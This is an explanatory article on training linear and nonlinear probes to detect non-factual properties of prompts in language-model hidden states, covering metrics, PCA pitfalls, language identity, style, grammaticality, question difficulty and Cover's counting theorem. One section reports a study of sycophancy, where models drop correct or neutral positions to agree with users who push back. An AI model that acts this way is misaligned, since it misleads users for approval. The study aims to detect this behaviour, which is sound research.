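# Testing with linear and nonlinear probes whether hidden states encode non-factual properties of a prompt

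## What is a probe, and what is it asked to find in a prompt?

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal states of a language model. Without changing the model, researchers run texts through it, record the numbers it computes, and train the probe to predict a label for each text from those numbers. If the probe does well on texts outside its training set, the numbers carry information about the label. Researchers have used probes for more than a decade, at first mostly to study grammar and word meaning, and later to study whether a statement is true. Probes are also used in engineering. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares several probe designs with classifiers that are themselves language models. Newer work tests probes on properties that a text need not state, such as who wrote it, its style, its language or its purpose.

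### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information from other positions into a token's vector, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each vector separately. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate this with the word "bat", whose vector may start with features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final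 position into a probability for every possible next token.

The hidden state is the vector a model computes for one token after a given layer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, describe it as a running sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward steps up to that layer. In the models they study, it has several thousand coordinates. Other papers call it an activation or an embedding.

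Most current language models use causal attention, which means that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The hidden state of a prompt's first token therefore depends on that token alone, at every layer. Only the last token's state can draw on the whole prompt, which is why many probing studies record only that state. Before the first attention step, it holds little more than the token's identity, such as the fact that it is a comma. Each layer can then add information from earlier tokens. But the model doesn't have to summarize the whole prompt in this one vector, because attention can return to earlier positions at each layer. A property that a probe fails to find in the last token's state may still be encoded elsewhere.

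Suppose a researcher runs a thousand prompts through a model and saves the last token's hidden state after layer 10 for each one. Each state is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. The points whose prompts share a label, such as all excerpts from one novel, form an ensemble, or cloud. To test whether the hidden states encode the label, the researcher checks whether the clouds lie in different enough regions that a boundary drawn using some of the points also divides the rest.

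Two sets of points are linearly separable if a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, can divide them completely. A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Authors often use the term more loosely. For example, *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) calls rhetorical and information-seeking questions linearly separable but notes that the separation is imperfect.

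### Factual and non-factual properties

The standard factual property is truth. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained probes on the state of the final token in simple true or false statements about cities, animals and other topics. Both linear and nonlinear probes scored at least 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A city's location and an event's date are factual in the same sense. Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a prompt?*, cite earlier findings on both and contrast them with what they call "intangible" aspects of a prompt, which in their study are the authorship and style of passages from novels. They find it unsurprising that a model keeps track of facts, since it needs them to continue a text sensibly. A similar argument could apply to style, because a good continuation of a page by Virginia Woolf should sound like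 Woolf.

As a rough test, a property is non-factual if rewriting the text can change its label while preserving every claim. Translating "Paris is in France" into Spanish changes its language but not its truth. Negating it makes it false but leaves it in English. Haller and colleagues rewrote statements using typos, translations, negations and an inverted word order they call "Yoda speak". Their truth probes scored worse as the wording became less like ordinary text, even though they trained new probes on the rewritten statements. The distinction is therefore less clear in the hidden states, where phrasing can make a factual property harder to find.

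Sentiment is a borderline case. Sadeghi and Becker probe for it with 2,000 Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative. The label records the writer's attitude, which is close to tone. But a reviewer who reports that the soup came cold and the bill was wrong is expressing that attitude through facts, and rewording the review without changing those facts won't make it favourable. A sentiment probe may rely on the tone, the reported events, or both. The rhetorical questions that Yao and colleagues study are a clearer example of a non-factual property, since the same sentence ("Do you really believe that?") can be a challenge or a request for information, depending on the conversation.

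Some labels fall outside the distinction. The probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predict whether a model will answer a question correctly before the model starts answering. This label depends on both the model and the prompt, so the same prompt could have a different label for a different model.

### Linear probes

Write h for a hidden state and y for its label, +1 or −1. A linear probe computes a score

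s(h) = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each coordinate of h, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant offset. A positive score means that the probe predicts class +1, a negative score class −1. The points with a score of exactly zero form the hyperplane, and w is the direction at right angles to it. All linear probes have this form, and they differ only in how they arrive at w and b.

The simplest recipe is the difference of means. Average the hidden states in each class to get μ₊ and μ₋, and set

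w = μ₊ − μ₋

with b chosen so that the boundary passes halfway between the two averages. This involves no optimisation at all.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) looks for the hyperplane with the widest empty strip, or margin, around it. If one scales w and b so that the nearest training points on either side score exactly +1 and −1, the strip has width 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The widest strip therefore goes with the shortest w. Real ensembles usually overlap, so the SVM has to tolerate some violations, and it prices them with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·s(h)). The loss is zero for a point on the correct side and outside the strip, and it rises steadily as the point moves into the strip and across the boundary. Training minimises

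(1/N) Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b)) + λ‖w‖²

over the N training examples. The last term is a penalty on large weights. A larger λ gives a wider margin and accepts more violations. As λ shrinks towards zero on separable data, the solution approaches the widest strip with no violations.

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability,

p(y = +1 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(h)))

and chooses w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. In practice it too carries a penalty. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which probes for whether a sentence is grammatical, minimises

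−(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + α‖w‖²

on last-token states, and its authors tune α on a separate development set. Unlike the hinge loss, the logistic loss never falls quite to zero, so even points far from the boundary retain a slight pull on it.

Six points in two dimensions are enough to show how the recipes can disagree. The positive class is (3, 3), (5, 2) and (7, 1), and the negative class is (1, 1), (0, 0) and (−1, 2).

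The closest pair from opposite classes is (1, 1) and (3, 3), and the SVM puts its boundary halfway between them, on the line x₁ + x₂ = 4. Scaling the scores of these two points to −1 and +1 gives w = (0.5, 0.5) and b = −2. The strip is 2.83 wide, which is the distance between the two points. The other four points could move without shifting the boundary, as long as each stayed on its own side of the strip.

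The difference of means uses all six points. The class averages are (5, 2) and (0, 1), so w = (5, 1), and a boundary through their midpoint requires b = −14.

| Point | Class | SVM score | Difference-of-means score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | + | 1.0 | 4 |
| (5, 2) | + | 1.5 | 13 |
| (7, 1) | + | 2.0 | 22 |
| (1, 1) | − | −1.0 | −8 |
| (0, 0) | − | −2.0 | −14 |
| (−1, 2) | − | −1.5 | −17 |
| (2, 3) | new | 0.5 | −1 |

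Both probes classify all six training points correctly but disagree about the new point, (2, 3). The SVM places it in the positive class, though it lies inside the strip, closer to the boundary than the strip's edge. A logistic probe with the same weights would give it a 0.62 probability of being positive. The difference-of-means probe places it in the negative class.

The two methods disagree because the positive points are spread widely along the first coordinate, and the difference of means does not account for that spread. The Fisher discriminant multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance, which gives less weight to directions in which each class varies a lot. For these six points, it gives the direction (5, 7), which is much closer to the SVM's (1, 1) than to the mean difference's (5, 1), and it classifies the new point as the SVM does.

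The same pattern turns up in real hidden states. Yao and colleagues trained all three probes on questions from Twitter and Reddit and measured the cosine between the resulting directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The SVM and logistic directions had a cosine close to 1 at every layer. The difference of means had a cosine with either of them that was mostly below 0.7 on the Twitter data and about 0.5 on the Reddit data. There is some theoretical reason for the SVM and logistic directions to be so similar. Sadeghi and Becker point out that when the classes are separable and there are fewer examples than dimensions, a logistic probe tends towards the maximum-margin direction as its penalty approaches zero. For most purposes, then, it matters little whether one uses an SVM or logistic regression, but using the difference of means instead can matter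 a good deal.

### A probe whose boundary can bend

The usual nonlinear probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network. With one hidden layer it computes

z = ReLU(Uh + c), then s(h) = v·z + b

where U is a matrix of weights, c a vector of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is in effect a little linear probe that stays silent on one side of its own hyperplane. By adding up several of them, the MLP can build a boundary with corners in it.

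Take (1, 0) and (0, 1) as positive and (0, 0) and (1, 1) as negative. No straight line divides them. Two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), do the job: their sum minus 0.5 gives both positive points a score of 0.5 and both negative points −0.5. For more than two classes the MLP produces one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sarfati and colleagues divide the work in this way, with a linear SVM for pairs of novels and an MLP for telling many apart. (An SVM can also bend its boundary, by means of a device called a kernel, but in probing the linear version is the usual one.)

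An MLP probe's flexibility also gives it far more capacity to memorise its training examples. On hidden states with 4,000 coordinates, a linear probe has about 4,000 weights, while an MLP with 32 hidden units has about 128,000. Researchers sometimes measure this capacity with a control task, in which the labels are random.

There is also a more principled reason to start with a linear probe. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of what neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists mean by "representation", distinguishes the information a state carries from the format of that information. Many researchers consider linearly decodable information to be in a usable format because a later stage of processing could extract it with only a weighted sum, though this doesn't show that any later stage does.

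### Measuring success

A probe with thousands of weights can often fit its training labels perfectly, so its score on those examples is weak evidence of what it has learned. Researchers therefore report held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on examples that the probe did not train on. Yao and colleagues use the original split of their Twitter dataset, with 3,200 questions for training, 797 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They fit the weights on the training set, choose between versions of the probe on the validation set, and report the result on the test set. Cross-validation makes better use of smaller datasets. Haller and colleagues use six-fold cross-validation, in which they divide the examples into six parts and hold out each part in turn.

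Preprocessing must also keep information about the test examples out of the probe. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore standardises every coordinate of the hidden state using only the training split. Standardising matters because hidden states differ greatly in scale between models. Sadeghi and Becker report an average within-class variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in a Llama model and of 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. Without standardising, a penalty on large weights that barely affects a probe on the Gemma model could severely weaken one on the Llama model.

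Accuracy has a weakness when the classes are unequal. In the Reddit dataset that Yao and colleagues use, 609 of 971 questions are rhetorical, so a classifier that answered "rhetorical" every time would be right for 63% of them. Many studies therefore report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one:

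AUROC = P(s(h₊) > s(h₋))

with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 whatever the class sizes.

Accuracy and AUROC can disagree. Suppose we test the SVM from the toy example on four held-out points, the positives (2, 4) and (4, 3) and the negatives (1, 2) and (3, 2). The positives score 1.0 and 1.5, and the negatives score −0.5 and 0.5. The sign of the last score is wrong, so accuracy is 75%. But both positives score higher than both negatives, so the AUROC is 1. The direction separates the two classes, but the offset b puts the boundary in the wrong place for these points. AUROC doesn't depend on b, so it is a good measure of whether a direction separates two ensembles but a poor guide to how often a probe with a fixed threshold would err.

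Neither number means much without something to compare it with. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score could be compared with the result of always guessing the most common class, the score of a probe on the states of a model with random weights, or human performance. For properties of a whole prompt, another natural choice is a text-only baseline, a classifier that receives the words but no hidden states.

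The experimenter also has to choose a layer. A model with 32 layers has 32 sets of hidden states, and the best of 32 noisy test scores will tend to overstate how well the probe works. Haller and colleagues report the best-performing layer for each model and probe. Sadeghi and Becker fixed theirs in advance, at about 0.44 of the model's depth, and then checked ten depths. Averaged over the concepts they tested, the chosen layer came within 0.004 AUROC of the best one in every model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* avoids the problem by reporting every layer.

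Probes usually read the hidden state of the last token, but the evidence for this choice is mixed. Yao and colleagues compared it with the average of all token states and found that, with the difference-of-means probe, the two did about equally well in early layers, at an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.65. In deeper layers the last token generally did better, at around 0.8. This fits how causal attention works, since the last token needs several layers to gather information from earlier tokens, while averaging includes their states directly. But *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (2025), which predicts emotional states and traits such as empathy and distress from people's writing, finds that averaged states outperform the last token more often than the reverse. A writer's traits may show faintly throughout a text, which would favour averaging, but the two studies differ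 in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

The kind of text a probe will be used on also matters. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares logistic and difference-of-means probes on medical questions, using the layer that worked best for textbook-style wording. The two performed similarly in most registers. On questions written in the style of notes, the difference-of-means probe did better in all four models, by an average of 0.07 AUROC. A plausible explanation is that the logistic probe fitted peculiarities of its training texts that averaging removed.

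### Where the method came from

Belinkov traces probing in language research to 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from static word vectors, which give each word a single vector regardless of context. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the hidden states of a translation system, and over the next two years several groups probed vectors for whole sentences. They all used classifiers because nobody could tell what these vectors contained by looking at them.

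Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, brought the idea to image recognition and named the classifiers "probes". They trained a separate linear classifier on every layer of a network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probe's error fell almost without interruption, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. Deeper layers contain no information about the image that the input lacks, so the error fell because they represent that information in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. They also noted that probes can be trained on labels other than those the network was built to predict, which probing for style or authorship requires. However, in a small network for handwritten digits, the layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2% even before training, when their weights were random.

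Neuroscientists had been doing much the same thing for years, and *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the origin of probing to neuroscience. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes the procedure. A scanner measures activity in many small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, while a person looks at pictures. Each viewing becomes a point in a space with one dimension per voxel. A linear classifier learns a boundary from some of the viewings, and the researchers test it on the others.

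An earlier, simpler method needed no trained classifier. In 2001 Haxby and colleagues split their recordings in half and tested whether activity patterns for the same category correlated more strongly than patterns for different categories. The patterns distinguished faces from other objects even when the analysis left out the region that specialists had taken to be the brain's face module. Kamitani and Tong (2005) then used a linear classifier to decode the orientation of the lines a person was looking at. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* explains that a typical voxel contains some 40,000 neurons, and that most researchers had assumed their different preferences would average out. Slight biases remained, too weak to be much use in a single voxel, but a weighted sum over many voxels made it possible to decode the orientation. A linear probe likewise computes a weighted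 sum of the coordinates of a hidden state. Neuroscientists also debated early on how to interpret successful decoding. Ritchie and colleagues contend that decodability is by itself a poor guide to what the brain represents, because researchers seldom know which information their classifier has used.

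## What non-factual properties have probes found?

Researchers have trained probes to predict the language of a sentence, whether it is grammatical, what kind of thinking a question calls for, and whether a model has given in to a user's pushback. The accuracy of these probes ranges from only moderately better than chance to nearly perfect. Part of the difference may come from how easily one could guess each label from single words.

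### Language identity

Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained probes on six multilingual models to distinguish English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese sentences, a task where chance accuracy is 20%. They fitted a linear probe and an MLP to the final token's hidden state at each of the 268 layers across these models, using 5,000 training and 2,500 validation sentences per language.

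Before any attention step, accuracy averaged 18% to 20% in every model. After the first layer, it was between 93% and 99.8%. Causal attention explains the jump, since the final token's vector first receives information from the rest of the sentence in the first attention step. The starting score is a little odd, because Chinese sentences normally end in their own full stop (。), and that token alone should identify them. Perhaps the final position held the same token in all five languages, such as an end-of-text marker.

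Kim and Lee report that accuracy exceeds 90% in all later layers and that the MLP's advantage averages less than one point. Their results for individual models are mostly consistent with this. Averaged over layers and languages, the linear probe scored 92.9% to 96.2% in five of the six models, and the MLP scored within half a point of it. In the sixth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the linear probe averaged 85.5% and the MLP 89.9%. The linear probe did worst on Chinese sentences, averaging 71.6% across layers and 59.2% at the last layer, while the MLP averaged 80.1%. Part of the language signal in this model may need a curved boundary, but both probes made at most three passes through the training data, so the linear probe may instead have learned more slowly.

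High accuracy is not surprising here, because a classifier that looked for Chinese characters and a few common words such as "the", "der" and "los" would do very well. Kim and Lee give no text-only baseline, but they argue that the models rely on more than surface features. To test this, they assigned every token in a model's vocabulary to the language whose probe direction it matched best, then calculated what share of the tokens assigned to each language belonged to it. The share was 53% to 70% for English but never above 2.0% for Spanish, French or German. This is weak evidence, because they identified tokens in those three languages by accented letters, which most words in those languages lack. A probe can also depend on the words of a sentence without its weights resembling the vectors of those words.

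### A signal outside the main directions of variance

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined where in the hidden state models encode the language of a sentence. They ran 1,012 sentences through 21 models from five families. Each sentence appeared in ten languages, so a probe could not identify the language from the topic. A logistic probe on the full hidden state scored at least 0.96 at every layer of every model, where chance is 0.1.

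They then divided each hidden state into two parts using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. It takes no account of labels. If the variances along these directions are λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, the first k components retain the share

(λ₁ + … + λ_k) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

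of the total. Holmström and colleagues kept the smallest number of components that retained 98%, with a minimum of two. They trained one probe on those components and another on everything that PCA would have discarded.

In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, two components accounted for at least 98% of the variance. The probe on those two components scored about 0.09, which is no better than guessing, while the probe on the remaining directions scored about 0.99. The smallest BLOOM model needed 20 components to reach 98% at the layer measured, and the probe on its main components never scored below 0.77. The OPT and XGLM models needed hundreds or thousands of components. In those models, the probe on the main components did about as well as one on the full state, and the probe on the remaining directions did poorly.

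For example, suppose that the first coordinate of a hidden state has a standard deviation of 100 for reasons unrelated to language, and that the second is +1 for French and −1 for German. With equal numbers of each, the variances are 10,000 and 1. The first principal component therefore retains 99.99% of the variance but contains no information about the language, which can be read perfectly from the second component's 0.01%. Holmström and colleagues did not standardise the coordinates before PCA. Doing so would solve the problem in this example, but not always when the large variation is spread across many coordinates.

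The comparison is somewhat uneven, because one probe had only two dimensions with which to distinguish ten languages, while the other had between about 1,000 and 5,000. Testing a probe on two directions drawn at random from the remainder would have been a useful further check. Even so, someone who kept only the components that account for 98% of the variance in these hidden states before probing would have wrongly concluded that the middle layers did not encode language.

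Researchers often reduce hidden states to a smaller number of components so that the probe has fewer weights to fit. Whether this harms the probe depends on the property and on how many components they keep. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the best accuracy for each main target varies by no more than five percentage points between 4 and 64 components. *H-Probes* (2026), which looks for the structure of a tree that a prompt describes, finds that 10 components retain about 90% of the variance in most layers, but the probe still improves substantially between 10 and 50. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) probes for the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign while watching a random process. Its probes level off at around 64 to 128 components out of 2,048, and those with few components do worst in the middle layers.

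The share of variance retained is therefore a poor guide to how many components to keep. It is safer to choose the number by accuracy on validation data and to run at least one probe on the full hidden state. In their study of rhetorical questions, Yao and colleagues worked mainly with 64 components, then checked that the main trends for their difference-of-means probe were similar in the original space. A penalty on large weights also biases a probe against low-variance directions, though more mildly, because the probe needs large weights to use them.

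### Style among the largest components

Style can show the opposite pattern. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) looked for stylistic differences without labels, using only the two largest principal components. They sampled 30 responses to a single prompt, averaged the second-to-last layer's hidden states over each response's tokens, and applied PCA to the 30 averages. This is not strictly a probe, since they didn't train anything to predict a label.

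To interpret each component, the researchers shifted the model's hidden states along it in both directions while the model wrote, then had a second language model name the main stylistic difference in one word, such as "formality" or "sarcasm". They repeated this for 20 prompts. Eight people also listed the stylistic controls they wanted for each prompt, producing 245 different requests. A component counted as a match if a model that compares short texts scored its name as close enough in meaning to a request.

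For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the components matched. With PCA on ordinary text embeddings of the same responses, only 38.4% did, and many of the components reflected response length or shared vocabulary. The gap suggests that PCA can extract style more easily from the hidden states than from those text embeddings. It is unclear how much of the 72.8% comes from the naming step, because a model that has to name a stylistic difference in one word will often say something like "formality", which people often ask to control. Naming random directions in the same way would show how many matches to expect by default. The hidden-state analysis also did not control for length or formatting.

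The result differed in DeepSeek-7B-Chat, where only 35.3% of the components matched and the largest ones mostly reflected structure and format. Mallavarapu and Gu did not examine that model's smaller components, which may encode style, just as smaller components encode language in the Qwen3 models.

The contrast with language arises because a property's variance depends on the dataset as well as on the model. PCA ranks directions by how much the hidden states vary along them in a particular set of texts. All 30 responses answered the same prompt, so their subject hardly changed, and style was one of the few things left to vary. The passages from novels that Sarfati and colleagues studied also differ in characters, setting and plot, so their style might not appear in the first two components.

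### Grammaticality

A sentence can be grammatical but improbable, or ungrammatical but common. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is an easy slip to make, while a correct sentence about an unusual event may never have appeared anywhere before. Since language models learn by predicting text, a probe for grammar might really be detecting how probable the model finds a sentence. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* compares the two. It measures the probability of a sentence by the average log-probability of its T tokens,

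(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

which keeps long sentences from scoring lower merely because they are long.

The authors trained their probes on about 50,000 ordinary sentences and copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then tested the probes on collections of sentences designed by linguists. The largest, BLiMP, consists of 67 datasets of English sentence pairs that differ in one small respect, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". On BLiMP, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.79 across six models, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for sentence probability.

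The gap was smaller when each method only had to choose the better sentence in a pair. The probes were right 80% to 88% of the time and sentence probability 75% to 80%. The two sentences in a pair share most of their words, so rare vocabulary no longer distorts the comparison. On pairs that differed in plausibility rather than grammar, sentence probability did better than the probes. The rank correlation between probe scores and sentence probability ranged from 0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and test set.

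The hidden states also contain sentence probability. Linear regression on the last-token state explained 51% to 68% of the variance in sentence probability. The same vector can therefore carry both quantities, and a probe trained for one does not simply recover the other.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They applied a difference-of-means probe to the last-layer hidden state of each sentence's final punctuation mark. They fitted the probe to 1,600 example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on all 67 BLiMP datasets. They counted a probe as successful on a dataset if it beat probes trained with shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points.

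Larger models generally succeeded on more of the 67 datasets. The smallest, Pythia-14m, succeeded on 9 (13.4%), and Qwen3-14B succeeded on 63 (94.0%). These percentages are shares of datasets, not probe accuracies. In a later experiment, the successful English probes in five of the strongest models averaged 66.6% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The authors did not search for the best layer or a more powerful probe, so these accuracies probably understate what the hidden states contain.

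The controls are the most useful part of the study. In one, Li and Kim trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that had only learned to detect probability should then have failed, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. In another, they probed the token just before the one that made a sentence ungrammatical. The two sentences in a pair don't yet differ in grammaticality at that point, and the probes detected essentially no difference.

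They also tested whether the probes were detecting sentences that people find odd for other reasons. Probes for grammar succeeded on 11.2% of datasets about properties such as plausibility, truth and how easily a sentence evokes an image, compared with 55.9% of grammar datasets. To remove the overlap, they took the probe direction θ and the direction φ for one of these other properties, and subtracted the part of θ that lay along φ:

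θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

The new direction θ′, which is orthogonal to φ, detected grammatical errors about as well as θ had. When φ came from other grammar datasets instead, the probe's performance fell to chance, which confirms that the procedure can remove a signal that is present. Of the properties in this section, grammaticality has the best evidence that probes are not just detecting something correlated with it.

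### The kind of thinking a question demands

Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals, has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, tested whether a probe could identify a question's level from the last token's hidden state, before the model answers. They used 1,128 questions, 188 per level, from two educational datasets that were already labelled. A logistic probe reached about 90% accuracy in each of four models, where chance is 16.7%. It first reached that accuracy at layer 2 in a Qwen model and at layer 11 in a Gemma model.

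Questions at different levels tend to contain different verbs. "Define" suggests remembering, "justify" suggests evaluating and "design" suggests creating. Raimondi and Gabbrielli therefore trained two baselines on the text alone. One used TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection. It scored 73%. The other used sentence embeddings from a separate model and scored 62%. Word counts alone therefore account for most, but not all, of the probe's advantage over chance.

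The remaining 17 points could reflect information about how demanding a question is, or a better representation of its wording. The questions averaged 13 words, and a TF-IDF classifier trained on fewer than a thousand of them has no information that "devise" means much the same as "design", which a large model has learned from its own training. The sentence embeddings should have had a similar advantage, so their low score counts somewhat against the second explanation, but a text classifier trained on more such questions would be a stricter baseline.

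Most of the probe's mistakes were between neighbouring levels, where human graders also disagree, while the baselines' mistakes were more scattered. The main exception was that the probe confused "apply" with "create". The authors suspect this is because both often take the form of a command, which would mean that the probe relies partly on the form of the question after all. They also checked length and found no significant difference between levels, though only narrowly (p = 0.053). The questions came from two datasets, so if some levels came mostly from one of them, the probe could have gained accuracy by recognising the dataset.

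### Two kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or its own stated position. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguish factual sycophancy, in which the model accepts a false claim that it has just seen corrected, from opinion sycophancy, in which it abandons a neutral position and endorses the user's view. They wrote conversations in which the user objects to the assistant's first reply with one of ten stock phrases, such as "No, that's not true." They then had Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B respond. GPT-5 labelled each response, and a human annotator agreed with its labels on 88% of a sample of 100.

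For each model and each kind of sycophancy, the study kept 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations with the same average length. It trained logistic probes on the state of the token that ends the response, by which point the model had already responded sycophantically or not. The AUROCs were as follows:

| Model | Tested on | Probe trained on the same kind | Probe trained on the other kind | TF-IDF on the responses |
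|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Factual | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Gemma | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Llama | Factual | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Llama | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

In Gemma, word counts do almost as well as the probe, as expected when a sycophantic reply opens with something like "You are absolutely right". In Llama, the probe has a clearer advantage, particularly for opinions.

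The two probe columns show that a probe trained on one kind of sycophancy still works well on the other in Gemma but loses much of its accuracy in Llama. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma has a largely shared representation of the two kinds and Llama has more distinct ones. Their results fit this, but the drop in Llama could also occur because it words its factual and opinion concessions differently. Training the TF-IDF classifier on one kind and testing it on the other would help distinguish these explanations.

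Another probe separated factual from opinion sycophancy with an AUROC of 1.00 in both models. The same test on non-sycophantic conversations gave 0.99 and 1.00. The probe could therefore have succeeded by detecting whether a conversation was about a fact or an opinion, regardless of how the model responded, so its score alone is not strong evidence for two distinct kinds of sycophancy.

At the last layer, the direction that best separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic responses accounted for 84.7% of the variance in Llama but 0.1% in Gemma. Keeping only the largest principal components would therefore probably preserve the signal in Llama but could delete it in Gemma.

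### Which properties are easy to separate?

Language is the only one of these properties that probes separate almost every time, and it is also the one that single words reveal most reliably. Sycophancy in Gemma shows the same pattern to a lesser degree, with probes scoring high and word counts doing nearly as well. Probes tend to score lower on properties that do not depend on particular words. For example, whether "themselves" or "itself" is an error depends on the subject of the sentence, and grammaticality probes do only moderately well on such pairs. Rhetorical questions can have the same wording as sincere ones, and Yao and colleagues found that probes separate the two imperfectly.

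The cognitive level of a question fits the pattern less well. Probes predict it with about 90% accuracy, well above what word counts achieve. If the gap remained with a stronger text-only baseline, this would be the best example here of a property that is easy for probes to predict but not fully predictable from the words alone.

The tests were not equally hard, though. The language and Bloom probes were tested on new examples from their training datasets, while the grammaticality probes were tested on sentences from a different source, with different kinds of errors. This difference can matter a lot. For example, Llama's probe for factual sycophancy scored 0.91 on factual sycophancy but only 0.61 on the other kind.

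Grammaticality can also look easy or hard to detect depending on which errors the experimenter includes. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* reversed its experiment, training probes on BLiMP and testing them on ordinary sentences against damaged ones, and the AUROC rose to 0.97 or 0.98. These probes were also tested on a source they weren't trained on, but a sentence with several words missing or out of order is much easier to recognise than one with the wrong pronoun.

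## When are two sets of hidden states separable by chance?

When a hidden state has more coordinates than the training set has examples, a linear probe can nearly always separate those examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Even if a thousand prompts were labeled by coin toss, a hyperplane could nearly always separate the heads from the tails. In this case, perfect separation of the training data is no evidence that the hidden states encode the label.

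### Counting the labellings

There are 2^N ways to sort N points into two classes. A counting theorem that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the number of these labellings that a hyperplane can reproduce. For N points in d dimensions and a hyperplane with an offset, the number is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The points have to be in general position, meaning that no line contains three of them, no plane contains four, and so on up to hyperplanes, which may contain at most d.

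*Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), an earlier report, gives the formula for hyperplanes through the origin, where the sum stops one term earlier. An offset has the same effect as exactly one extra dimension, because it acts like a weight on an added coordinate that equals 1 for every point. Cover and Efron credit the two- and three-dimensional cases of the underlying geometry to Steiner in 1826.

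Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of the existing points that some hyperplane through the origin reproduces. If one such hyperplane can also pass through the new point, a slight tilt puts that point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. If none can, it gives rise to only one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings that double is the count for one dimension fewer. Writing S(N, d) for the number of separable labellings,

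S(N+1, d) = S(N, d) + S(N, d−1)

and applying this repeatedly produces the sum.

The formula for hyperplanes with an offset can be checked on the four corners of a square. With N = 4 and d = 2, it gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. The other two put opposite corners in the same class, the arrangement that needed a multilayer perceptron in the earlier example.

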